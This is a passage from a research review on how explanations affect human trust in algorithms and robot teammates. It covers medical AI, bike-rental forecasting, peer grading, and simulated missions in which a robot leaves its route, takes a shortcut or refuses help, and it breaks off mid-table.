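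The explanations raised how well people felt they understood the algorithm by about 1.5 points and their willingness to use it by 0.7 to 0.8 points. They did not make people less willing to use a doctor. In one experiment, people who had read an explanation were as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor. In the other, they were still about 0.6 points more willing to use the doctor, roughly half the gap without an explanation. These people felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor, so felt understanding cannot have been the only reason they preferred doctors.

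Because the researchers assigned the explanations at random, we can reasonably conclude that the explanations caused the greater willingness. It is harder to show that they worked by making people feel they understood the algorithm. The diagram also showed people that the algorithm looks for sensible things, so they may have concluded that it was good at the job. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing the diagram with an equally clear explanation of a method that sounds crude. If understanding itself makes people willing, both explanations should increase willingness, but if people only want signs of competence, the explanation of the crude method should have no effect or make them less willing.

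To observe behaviour, Cadario and colleagues showed adverts for a skin cancer app 14,013 times in Google search results. One version said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the version with the explanation about 6 percent of the time and on the plainer one about 3 percent.

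Clicking on an advert takes little effort and does not show that anyone went on to trust a diagnosis. The people who clicked did not rate their understanding, and the longer advert may just have been more interesting. The result is still a useful check on the experiments, because people searching online did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to please the researchers.

### A transparent model for forecasting bike rentals

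Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people choose a model more often when they can see how it works. Their 280 participants forecast how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time of day and the type of day, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. Everyone learnt that the model used the same information and that its forecasts were off by about 80 bikes on average.

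The model adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information:

forecast = starting value + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

The effects are separate, so a graph can show each one exactly. Half of the participants saw these graphs, and the other half saw nothing about how the model worked.

Among the 180 people who had to choose between the model and their own forecasts, 63.9 percent of those who had seen the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who had not. This difference was not significant. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes made a much larger difference. It raised the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 percent, similar to what Dietvorst and colleagues found in their experiments.

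The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a useful effect of transparency. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 percentage points fewer people choosing the model to 18 points more. People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bikes instead of 116, but this could also be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy that small.

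The study differs from the medical experiments in several ways that could explain the weaker result.

| | Cadario and colleagues | Bohlen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnosing skin cancer | Forecasting hourly bike rentals |
| Human alternative | A doctor | The participant's own forecasts |
| Explanation | A simple diagram or a line in an advert | Six graphs of the model's general pattern |
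| Measure | Stated willingness to use the service, or clicks on an advert | Choice of forecaster, with up to £5 at stake, and accuracy |
| Effect of the explanation | Greater willingness and more clicks | No significant effect |

One difference is the evidence that the explanations worked. The medical experiments measured felt understanding and found that it rose. The bicycle study's two main outcomes were choice of forecaster and accuracy, so we can't tell whether the graphs made people feel that they understood the model. Participants saw the graphs before they knew that they would have to choose a forecaster, and the researchers did not check how closely participants looked at the graphs, so some may have skipped them and learned nothing from them.

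It also matters which human judgement the algorithm is compared with. The theory of projection is about how people think they understand someone else, but participants in the bicycle study compared the algorithm with their own judgement, which they presumably feel they understand very well. An explanation that makes people feel they understand an algorithm as well as they understand a doctor may still leave them feeling they understand it much less well than their own intuition about whether people cycle in the rain.

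There was also less to explain, since most people can guess why a forecast of bike rentals would depend on temperature, but not how software recognises a melanoma. The two studies also measured different things, stated willingness to use a service and choices with money at stake, and people may not choose as they say they would. An experiment that offered paid forecasts from a doctor and a diagnostic algorithm, with and without an explanation, would show how much this matters.

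So far, there is fairly good evidence that explanations make people say they are more willing to use medical AI, but only weak evidence that understanding an algorithm makes people rely on it when they have to give something up to do so.

### Trading explanations for accuracy

A model that people can understand is sometimes less accurate than one they cannot. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) investigated what people want in that case in seven studies with 2,475 participants, published as *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They call an AI interpretable if it is possible to know how the AI reaches its decisions and to explain this in non-technical terms.

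In the first study, 170 Americans rated how important an explanation was for each of twenty uses of AI, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person.

Representative samples in the United States and Britain gave nearly identical results, with average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. People rated explanations about 1.5 points more important when the stakes were high than when they were low, and nearly 0.6 points more important when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as jobs or medical treatment. In a further experiment that varied stakes and scarcity separately, for example in the allocation of vaccines, higher stakes and scarcity each made people care more about explanations.

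Nussberger and colleagues then found that participants valued interpretability at different levels of accuracy, but put accuracy first when they had to trade one for the other. They did so most when stakes were high and resources were scarce, which is also when they had said explanations were most important.

These attitudes need not conflict, because a patient may want an explanation very much and want the right diagnosis even more. She may also want the explanation largely to check that the diagnosis is right, in which case a guarantee of accuracy gives her much of what she wanted. The researchers worry that these attitudes could encourage the spread of AI systems that make important ethical decisions nobody can explain.

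People who think about the question for longer may weigh accuracy and explanations differently. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days on the subject. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because an explanation lets people learn from a decision and improve their prospects. Knowing that an algorithm is usually right doesn't help a rejected job applicant do this. Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent the public, but they had far more time to think of such reasons than people answering a survey.

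All these participants accepted the accuracy figures the researchers gave them, but people outside a study may doubt such figures. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that society may be worse off if it demands more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate humans. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, replies that clear evidence of better accuracy in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

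### Explanations that nobody reads

In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025) found that people feel they understand an algorithm better when they believe they could look up how it works, even if they never do. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. The effect depended on the target of the explanation and on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

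The false sense of understanding also led people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason. A company could therefore gain its customers' confidence by adding a link marked "How this works", even if the linked page explains nothing. Laws that give people a right to an explanation might have the same side effect on people who never ask for one.

The finding also makes the results on medical AI harder to interpret. Participants who received a diagram learnt something about how the algorithm works, but they also learnt that somebody was willing to explain it. Knowing this may have caused some of the increase in felt understanding. Researchers could measure how much by adding a third group that is offered the diagram but does not open it.

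Felt understanding is therefore a seriously flawed measure, because it can change when people have learnt nothing. It falls when they try to explain a process, and it rises when they could read an explanation but don't. A designer who wants calibrated trust should test whether users can predict when the system will fail, since a high rating of understanding may only mean that they feel reassured.

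### A familiar process and a puzzling act

These experiments are about general opacity, meaning how little people know about how a decision-maker usually works. They provide good evidence that people feel they understand humans better than algorithms, and that this feeling is partly an illusion. The recruiter experiment suggests that the illusion is one reason people trust humans more, though it leaves most of the gap in trust unexplained.

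Understanding how a machine works is different from understanding why it did a particular thing. A soldier might know exactly how her robot plans a route and still have no idea why it just turned off the path, because she cannot see what its sensors detected. Another soldier might know nothing about route planning but not be surprised, because she has seen the robot turn off the path many times. A diagram of the planning method would help the second soldier understand robots in general, but it would not tell the first why her robot turned.

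The recruiter experiment comes closest to testing a single unexplained decision, since all participants imagined being rejected without a reason. But they rated their trust only after the rejection, and none imagined passing the screening or receiving a reason. The experiment therefore cannot show whether either the rejection or the missing explanation lowered trust. Participants might have rated the algorithm just as far below the recruiter if both had offered them a job.

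When a human scout leaves the agreed route without saying why, a soldier who can imagine turning off herself may project a reason onto him, such as an obstacle ahead, and trust him more than she would trust a robot that did the same. If she can't think of a reason, she has nothing to project, and the scout may lose this advantage, much as the judge did among people who had read that the task was difficult. The human advantage after a surprising act may therefore shrink as the act becomes harder to explain.

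## Simulated teamwork: one unexpected act by a robot

Robinette and Wagner (2015) gave people a navigation task with a robot guide and found a significant loss of trust after a single failure (*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). A failure is a good reason to trust a robot less, but it is less clear how people react when a robot does something sensible that they did not expect and cannot explain.

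Three teams of researchers have run simulated missions in which a robot did something unexpected. In one mission it left a search route, in another it took a shortcut, and in the third it refused to help. The robot always had a reason, and the researchers varied what it told people about that reason.

### A robot leaves its search route

Lyons, aldin Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people online videos of a robot on a search-and-rescue mission. In one video the robot followed its planned path, and in another it unexpectedly left that path. The robot and a human held a debriefing after each search. After the search in which it left its path, the robot gave one of four kinds of explanation.

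Lyons works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which had made ten videos of this kind by 2020. The experiment probably used these or similar ones. Stars and Stripes' *Air Force lab wants to find out how to get humans to trust robots* (2020) describes a wheeled robot that goes down an office corridor, looks into rooms for signs of life and reports back to its operator. In one video it explains why it changed its route by saying, "I detected a hot coffee cup at the new location", which could mean that somebody was there. In another it admits that it did not take the requested route and says, "I have your best interest in mind".

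After the robot left its path, participants trusted it less and rated its ability, benevolence and integrity lower. They also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. The explanations that best limited the loss of trust gave the reason the robot had left the path, by drawing attention to its awareness of its surroundings.

The coffee cup is an explanation of this kind. A hot cup gives a working robot a reason to change its route, so the change is no longer much evidence of a fault, as with the turn towards the riverbed in the earlier calculation. The claim to have someone's best interest in mind is weaker evidence against a fault, because a broken robot could make the same claim about any route.

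Viewers could also check the robot's claim about the cup, because the video showed its infrared readings and highlighted a mug on its camera feed. If participants in the experiment saw the same thing, some of the benefit may have come from seeing that evidence.

This kind of explanation may also have worked because a robot that notices a warm cup and connects it with a missing person sounds capable. Hearing about the cup might raise people's trust even if nothing had puzzled them. Researchers could test this by having the robot report the cup while staying on its planned path. If trust rises just as much, the explanation works partly by showing the robot's ability.

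### People often do not ask why

*Explanation to Avert Surprise*, from the research institute SRI, presents a framework for explanations that reconcile what a machine did with what its partner expected. It lists events that should trigger an explanation even if no one asks for one.

In an experiment described in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021), participants marked victims and structural changes on a paper map while watching live video from a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the game Minecraft. A trained researcher secretly controlled the robot. Sometimes it departed from its plan, for example by skipping two rooms because the team had already searched them.

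The researchers planned to compare a robot that always explained such departures, one that explained them only when asked, and one that never did. But in pilot tests, most participants with the second robot did not ask for information, so the researchers added a fourth group, which they first trained to ask questions. This group communicated more than the group whose robot always explained, but did not perform better. Teams performed best when the robot volunteered a moderate amount of explanation.

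A designer therefore cannot assume that people who want a reason will ask for it. They may be too busy to type a question, or may not realise until later that there is anything to explain. A robot that explains its actions only when asked could lose a person's trust without any sign of it.

### A turn away from the bridge

The players in the river mission had good reason to expect the robot to cross the bridge. They had watched a video of the route and read that they must follow it strictly, because the helicopter pilot was relying on it. They had also walked the route with the robot in a training mission, when the river was full of water.

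In the actual mission, while the dry riverbed was still out of sight, the silent robot turned without explanation. The other robot announced that "a faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up". Players noticed the change. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how closely the robot had kept to the plan at 6.3 after the training mission and 3.8 after the actual one.

Just after the turn, players rated the explaining robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher than the silent robot's, again out of 7. By the end of the mission, the gap was 0.8 points. Kox and colleagues report the average for all 82 players at each pause and the gap between the two groups at the last three pauses. Approximate averages for each robot can be calculated from these figures. The gap before the turn is an estimate from the overall averages.

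| When players rated the robot | Explaining robot | Silent robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Just after the turn | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Before learning the outcome | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| After learning the outcome | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Trust in the silent robot fell by about a point after one unexpected turn, while trust in the robot that explained itself barely fell. Here the explanation seems to have prevented a trust violation rather than only limiting the damage.

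The gap between the robots, averaged over all four ratings, is about d = 0.9. That is roughly four times the average gap of 0.21 between people's responses to humans and to AI in the consumer experiments that Zehnle and colleagues pooled. The comparison is rough because the river mission used a different measure and its participants were mostly students. But it suggests that what a robot tells its partner can affect trust more than the fact that it is a robot.

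The explanations did not seem to distract the players. Players also had to count red and blue barrels, which stood for possible bombs. Those with the talking robot counted as accurately as the others and did not report a higher workload.

### Success, failure and a mistaken explanation

The mission ended with a message on the screen. Half of the players read that the riverbed had dried up and that the team had arrived two minutes early. The other half read that quicksand had blocked the crossing, so the team had missed the helicopter and the mission had failed.

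The mission's outcome made a larger difference than the explanation did. After reading the message, players whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than players whose mission had failed, although the robot had made the same decision in both cases. It was reasonable for the outcome to affect trust to some extent, because a robot that leads its partner into quicksand is a worse guide than one that finds firm ground.

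Kox and colleagues expected a failure to hurt the silent robot more, because players already distrusted it. They found no sign of this. A failure lowered trust in both robots by a similar amount, and a success raised it by a similar amount. If the two effects simply add up, the final averages were about these:

| | Mission succeeded | Mission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining robot | 5.7 | 4.1 |
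| Silent robot | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Trust in the silent robot that succeeded ended at about 5, almost where it had started, so a good result restored most of the trust lost after the unexplained turn. It also ended higher than trust in the explaining robot that failed, but with only about 20 people in each group, that difference was not statistically significant.

When the mission failed, players learnt that the robot's explanation, that the river had dried up, was only partly true. This gave them a reason to doubt what the robot told them as well as where it led them. Yet their trust fell about as much as that of players who had received no explanation. They may have seen the explanation as an honest mistake, or paid attention mainly to the result. The researchers favour something like the second view, citing the conclusion of Hidalgo and colleagues that people judge machines mainly by outcomes.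 They suggest that a robot that could discuss its decisions might shift attention back to its reasons.

### Which part of trustworthiness fell

The silent turn lowered ratings of the robot's ability and integrity, especially ability. Ratings of benevolence did not fall significantly, and they never differed significantly between the silent robot and the one that explained itself. Players apparently doubted that the robot knew what it was doing, but not that it meant to help them.

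Kox and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the mission was about how well the robot did its job and gave players little reason to question its purpose. But in the search-and-rescue videos, all three ratings fell when the robot left its path. The video experiment had more participants, so it was more likely to detect a small fall in benevolence. Its participants also watched a robot ignore a route that somebody had asked it to take, which may look more like disobedience than a detour does.

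Before the turn, players whose mission would later succeed were already giving the robot higher benevolence ratings than players whose mission would fail. Both groups had been through exactly the same events by then, so the difference can only be due to chance. Even groups of 41 people can differ noticeably from the start, so a small part of the 1.6-point effect of the outcome may also be due to chance.

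### A reason or just a voice

Only the explaining robot gave updates on its movements, so the 1.2-point gap is not the effect of a single explanation. Players may also have trusted that robot more just because it had a voice.

Kox and colleagues answer that the robot also talked during the training mission, where the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. A voice and routine updates therefore did not raise trust when the mission went as planned. The researchers suggest that players did not need updates then, because the video had already shown them what would happen.

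This is a fair reply, but it does not settle what mattered at the turn. A voice could be useless on a familiar route and still reassure players when a robot does something strange. From "moving to location: right turn", without the part about the river, players might have understood that the turn was deliberate and not a malfunction. No group in the experiment received only this message.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran a simulated evacuation in which a robot directed people one way while the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. They were deciding whether to follow a robot, not judging one that had just surprised them, so the finding may not apply to the river mission. Still, it is risky to assume that the message in that mission worked only because of what it said about the dry river.

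The Minecraft experiment shows how to separate the effect of a missing reason from the effect of a lack of communication. In the group that never received explanations, the robot still sent status updates, and it answered requests for a reason with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that". Chiou and colleagues did this so that participants would not confuse a robot that cannot explain itself with one that cannot communicate at all. Running the river mission with a robot like this would show how much of the gap is due to the missing reason.

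### A robot refuses to help

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an act that may be harder to forgive than a detour. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Between these shared tasks, the robot searched the building by itself, often out of sight.

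Halfway through the game, the player called for help with a fire and the robot did not come right away. It was helping someone else leave the building, but the player could not see this. The robot told 19 players only, "I'm busy." It told the other 19 that it could not come right now and added, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions the robot came after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same.

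The idea came partly from an earlier experiment by the same group, *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), in which people searched for imaginary gas leaks with two small rovers. At one stage, anyone who called a rover received the message "Robot is unavailable". Participants then doubted the rovers' willingness to help as well as their ability, so Webb and colleagues designed the new game to make people question the robot's integrity.

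The game paused nine times for players to rate their current trust in the robot from 1 to 10. The fourth rating came before the refusal and the fifth just after it.

| Average trust out of 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Share of the fall that players regained | 51% | 98% |

Trust fell even among players who received the explanation. It dropped by 3.21 points in that group, although they already knew about the evacuation when they gave the rating, and by 3.85 points in the group without an explanation. The explanation helped trust recover later. By the end of the game, trust had recovered almost fully among players who had received it, but only by about half among the others. The final ratings differed by 1.68 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

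The explanation may still have reduced the initial loss of trust a little. Trust fell 0.64 points less with the explanation, but with only 19 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether that difference was real or due to chance.

Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to rejection and think about the reason afterwards. But the first low ratings may also have been accurate. The question was about trust *now*, when the robot was not available to help. A player could fully believe the explanation about the evacuation and still conclude that she had to deal with the fire alone.

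The robot's return may also have made its explanation more believable. A player who reads that the robot must first help someone expects it to come back afterward, and it does so half a minute later. The robot also returns after telling a player "I'm busy," but she still does not know what was more important than her fire or whether the same thing will happen next time.

Even so, trust in the unexplained robot recovered more slowly than in the earlier calculation, where five correct acts restored nearly all of it. Players may have taken the refusal as a sign of the robot's priorities, and a few more extinguished fires would not disprove that.

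### What the questionnaire shows

Webb and colleagues also measured trust with a 20-question questionnaire before and after the game. Average scores fell from 70.59 to 64.24 in the group that read "I'm busy" (p = 0.047), and from 72.20 to 66.41 in the group that received the explanation (p = 0.090). Only the first fall was statistically significant, which the researchers take as further evidence that the explanation helped.

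The falls were 6.35 and 5.79 points, a difference of about half a point on a scale where the average score was around 70. One p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and the other is above it, but this does not show that the groups differ from each other. The researchers would have to compare the two falls directly to show that, and a difference of half a point between groups of 19 would be nowhere near significant.

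For example, suppose two diets are tested on 19 people each, and people lose 6.35 kilos on average with one and 5.79 with the other. If only the first loss is statistically significant, that doesn't show that the first diet works and the second does not.

The statistical test is another problem. The researchers compared scores from before and after the game with a Mann–Whitney test, which is meant for two separate groups, but the same people gave both sets of scores. A paired test would compare each player's two scores, and could well give different p-values. The same objection applies to the fall in trust just after the refusal, though that fall was so large that the choice of test hardly matters.

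The timing of the questionnaire also makes it a poor measure of the refusal's effect. Players first filled it in before they had tried the game, so their answers reflected what they expected of the robot. The change in their scores covers everything that happened in the next 20 minutes. The ratings during the game are better evidence, because players gave them just before and after the refusal and because the researchers compared the groups directly at the end.

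Answers to two individual questions are consistent with those ratings. Players who had received the explanation gave the robot higher scores after the game for integrity and for acting as part of the team, while scores in the other group fell. These are two of more than twenty questions, so the results are suggestive at best.

The researchers also tested whether people's general attitudes to robots predicted their trust. They did not before the game, but afterwards people with more negative personal attitudes trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.38, p = 0.018). Perhaps such people find it harder to forgive a refusal. But the result could be due to chance, because the researchers calculated eight correlations. Even if there were no real correlations, at least one of eight independent tests would give a p-value this low about one time in seven.

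### A curt refusal and a good excuse

"I'm busy" is a poor stand-in for no explanation because it is a sort of reason, and a rude one. A firefighter who gave this answer to a colleague's call for help would probably offend the colleague, even if the colleague knew what he was doing. Some of the difference in trust recovery could therefore come from the bluntness of this message rather than the information in the other.

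The longer message also contained an unusually good excuse, since nearly everyone would agree that rescuing a person from a burning building comes before putting out one more fire. The robot might have recovered much less trust if it had explained, just as politely, that it needed to recharge its battery.

The experiment would need at least two more messages to separate these influences. One would be polite but give no reason, such as "I can't come right now, but I will help as soon as I can." The other would give a clear but less noble reason. If the polite message worked as well as the story about the evacuation, players mainly wanted courtesy or a promise that the robot would return.

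Webb and colleagues mention an experiment by Bai and Chen (2024) that varied the reason a robot gave for departing from a person's instruction in a navigation task. The robot blamed its own integrity, its lack of ability or something external, or gave no explanation. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed something external, and worst when it blamed its integrity. This fits the results for the coffee cup, the dry river and the evacuation, which all place the cause of the robot's behaviour outside the robot.

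### Preventing a loss of trust and repairing one

The dry-river explanation prevented a fall in trust, while the evacuation explanation only helped trust to recover. One difference is that the robot kept leading the way and providing cover during the shortcut, so the player lost nothing at the time. The refusal left the player without the help she had asked for with the fire, and the explanation did not change that.

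When the robot gave no good reason, the silent turn lowered trust ratings by about a sixth of the scale's range, and "I'm busy" lowered them by more than two fifths. An explanation may resolve a small doubt but not a large one. The two drops are only loosely comparable, because the firefighting game used a single question, and answers to one question can vary more than an average over eleven.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also distinguishes keeping trust from regaining it. The model treats a person's trust in a delivery robot as either high or low, and estimates how likely it is to change after each delivery. When a delivery failed and the robot gave a long explanation, the probability that high trust stayed high was 0.74, but the probability that low trust became high was only 0.10. Short explanations were slightly better at keeping trust high but did not restore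 it once it was low.

These were failed deliveries, which give people more reason to distrust a robot than a sensible shortcut does. Still, the estimates suggest that trust is much easier to keep than to win back. Keeping trust is not always good, though, since high trust was most likely to survive, with a probability of 0.88, when the robot denied that it had made a mistake. The researchers think the denial led people to blame something else for the failure.

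An explanation can also come before the surprising act. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* describes an experiment in which some supervisors were told how a robot was expected to behave. The researchers measured trust partly by how willing supervisors were to work on their own task while the robot worked. By this measure, explanations helped counteract the effect of seeing an unfamiliar robot in an unknown environment.

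Such advance explanations work only for behaviour that somebody can foresee. For other cases, Kox and colleagues support a proposal that the robot either ask for permission before it does something unplanned or act alone only under conditions the team has agreed on beforehand. In the river mission, the soldier and the robot could have agreed to skip the bridge if the river was dry. When the robot turned, the soldier could then have inferred that the river was dry instead of wondering about the robot.

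### Players who could not leave

None of the three main experiments shows whether people would have stopped relying on the robot if they had been free to. Lyons and colleagues had participants watch videos. Players in the river mission had to follow the robot, and players in the firefighting game needed their teammate for half of the tasks.

Having no choice may also change the ratings. People who depend on a robot may feel less able to manage without it, and Kox and colleagues point out that low self-confidence can make people more willing to accept a robot's recommendations, even when they should not. But people could also be angrier with a robot that has just ignored the plan if they cannot walk away from it. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

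A simple change would let researchers measure reliance. After the refusal, players could choose before each shared fire whether to call the robot or use a slower method that they can manage alone. If those who had read "I'm busy" chose the slower method more often, the lower ratings would have a practical consequence. For this reason, Webb and colleagues have suggested letting people choose whether to collaborate.

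The missions were also short, and nobody lost anything when they went wrong. In the firefighting game, trust was still recovering when the game ended, so players who never received an explanation might have forgiven the robot after another hour, or they might have stayed wary permanently. People in real teams would also have known the robot for longer before the surprise. A soldier who had followed the same robot on fifty missions would have much more evidence to weigh against one strange turn.

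### The missing human teammate

In all three experiments, the partner that acted unexpectedly was a robot. Lyons and colleagues included a human in the debriefings and asked participants how responsible the human and the robot were. But the human was the robot's partner, and the four groups differed in the robot's explanation, so the study had no group in which a person left the search path.

The river mission is good evidence that one unexplained act can lower trust in a robot, even when the robot has done nothing wrong. Trust fell further in the firefighting game, but "I'm busy" may have caused part of that fall. Neither result shows that the robot lost more trust than a person would have. The explosives study, by the same group as the river mission, included a human partner, but the partner always gave a reason for what had happened.

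A human scout who changed course without saying why might lose more trust than the robot did. The soldier may resent him for not bother­ing to speak, or suspect cowardice or carelessness, which players had less reason to suspect in a robot. These reactions could cancel any advantage he gets from her assuming he had a good reason.

The firefighting game would suit a comparison between human and robot teammates. The teammate communicates through messages on a screen, so researchers could tell half of the players that a person in another room controls it and leave everything else unchanged. Using both messages in each half would create the four groups the comparison needs, though it would take many more than 38 players.

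## Experiments in which explanations fail, lower trust or misplace it

In the river mission and the firefighting game, a good reason helped a robot keep or regain people's trust. In the explosives study by Kox and colleagues, one reason lowered trust. That study also had a human partner, which the other two did not.

### A reason the listener rejects

After the explosion, the partner blamed a weak sensor in one mission (an error) and its decision to take the quickest route in the other (a choice). Participants rated the partner before the explosion, just after it and again after the explanation.

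| Explanation | Rating (1–5) | Before the explosion | Just after it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Just after the explosion, when nobody knew its cause, the ratings in the two missions were almost identical. The benevolence rating then returned to its starting level after the error explanation, but fell by another half point after the choice explanation.

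Until the partner spoke, a participant could assume that it had missed the device. The choice explanation ruled that out and made it clear that her partner would put her in danger to save time. Somebody can replace a weak sensor before the next mission, but a partner with these priorities will probably make the same choice again. So the lower rating may well have been accurate, and an explanation that lowers trust has not necessarily failed.

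Most of the participants were Dutch students, and Kox and colleagues suggest that soldiers, who are trained to put the mission first, would understand the choice better. They also think the timing may have mattered, because the partner revealed its priorities only halfway through the mission, which can look dishonest. They expect trust to fall less if the partner states its priorities beforehand, but they have not tested this.

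The wording may also explain part of the difference. In the error explanation, the partner admitted that it had failed to advise the participant correctly, which is close to an apology. In the choice explanation, it admitted the danger but did not say it was at fault. If it had said "I should not have put speed first", it might have recovered some of its benevolence rating.

The ability ratings are harder to explain. The researchers expected the choice explanation to restore them, since a partner that takes a risk deliberately has not failed at its task, and expected admitting to a weak sensor to help less. But ability ratings rose by about half a point in both missions. Participants may have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, as some of their comments suggest, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Or both explanations may have had little effect. Participants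 walked on for a while without another explosion before the last rating, and no partner stayed silent, so we can't tell from the study how far the ratings would have recovered without an explanation.

### The same reasons from a human partner

Average trust did not differ between the human and the robot (p = 0.88), nor did it change differently over time. If people judged humans by intentions and machines by outcomes, the human should have lost more trust after the choice, and the robot more after the error. After the choice explanation, the average benevolence rating was 2.7 for both.

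This is some evidence against a large difference, but it does not show that people treat the two equally. With 22 people per group and ratings that varied as much as these did, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in that last benevolence rating extends about 0.6 points in each direction. The choice explanation lowered benevolence by only 0.5 points. The robot's rating could therefore have fallen noticeably more or less than the human's without the study detecting it.

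The two partners were also more alike than a real soldier and a real robot would be. Both were characters on a screen who spoke a few scripted lines and could not hear a reply. Participants rated the human only slightly more human-like than the robot, at 2.7 versus 2.2 out of 5. Unlike a robot, a real soldier who leads someone past explosives risks his own life, but Kox and colleagues suspect participants hardly felt this difference in a game.

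Participants also rated whether they would take the partner on another mission. The ratings averaged about 3.0 after the error and 2.5 after the choice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants clearly liked the partner less after the choice, but the experiment could not show whether they would have stopped following it, because they were told to stay close to it throughout.

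### When more detail undoes the benefit

People can also lose trust when an explanation gives them too much information. The idea for an experiment on this came from a university course in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students were relieved when the instructor said he would adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when he showed them the original and adjusted grades side by side.

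Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested the same sequence with 103 learners on an online course. Each learner wrote an essay, graded it and then received a grade based on the marks of several other learners. An algorithm adjusted these marks for harsh, generous and unreliable graders. One group saw only the final grade. A second group also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw the individual marks and the adjustments as well. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

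Everyone then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What learners saw | Disappointed learners | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

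When learners saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. Explaining the grading procedure removed this difference, but adding the individual marks brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that trust is highest with a moderate amount of transparency, at least among people whose expectations the system has violated. People who got the grade they expected had little reason to read the explanation closely.

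The gap closed partly because disappointed learners' average trust was 0.70 points higher with the explanation, and partly because the other learners' average was 0.48 points lower. The second difference may be chance, and so may part of the first, since the published statistics imply only about 20 disappointed learners in the first group and about 15 in the third. The pattern is plausible but needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

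The extra detail may have hurt trust for several reasons. It may have confused people, since learners who saw the individual marks reported understanding the system less well than those who read only about the procedure. Understanding was one of the four questions behind the "trust" score, so confusion would lower the score even if people thought the grading just as fair. The marks may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. Or a learner who saw that her peers disagreed widely about her essay may have had good reason to doubt the grade. In that case, the shorter explanation left people with more trust than the grade deserved, because it hid a real weakness.

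The procedural explanation told learners that the system corrects for bias, which described how it works but also gave them a reason to think it fair. An equally long description of a crude procedure might not have helped.

### A trusted robot with a faulty camera

Whether an explanation raises or lowers trust matters less than whether it helps people trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. An explanation can raise trust without making people any better at this.

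In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people received an explanation for an automated aid's errors before they used it. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe such an explanation as more or less an excuse. The explanation made people trust the aid more even though the aid was unreliable, and it gave them no way to tell which of the aid's answers were wrong.

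Wang and colleagues wanted explanations that would help with that. In their online simulation, a person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building and declares it safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off each take about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team has to start again.

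For some participants the robot was always right, but for others it had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it declared some dangerous buildings safe. The robot gave no explanation, a statement of confidence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or a report of what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) added a version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. The two papers seem to share most of their data, since many of the averages are identical. The second covers 202 people and gives these results for the robot with the faulty camera.

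| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
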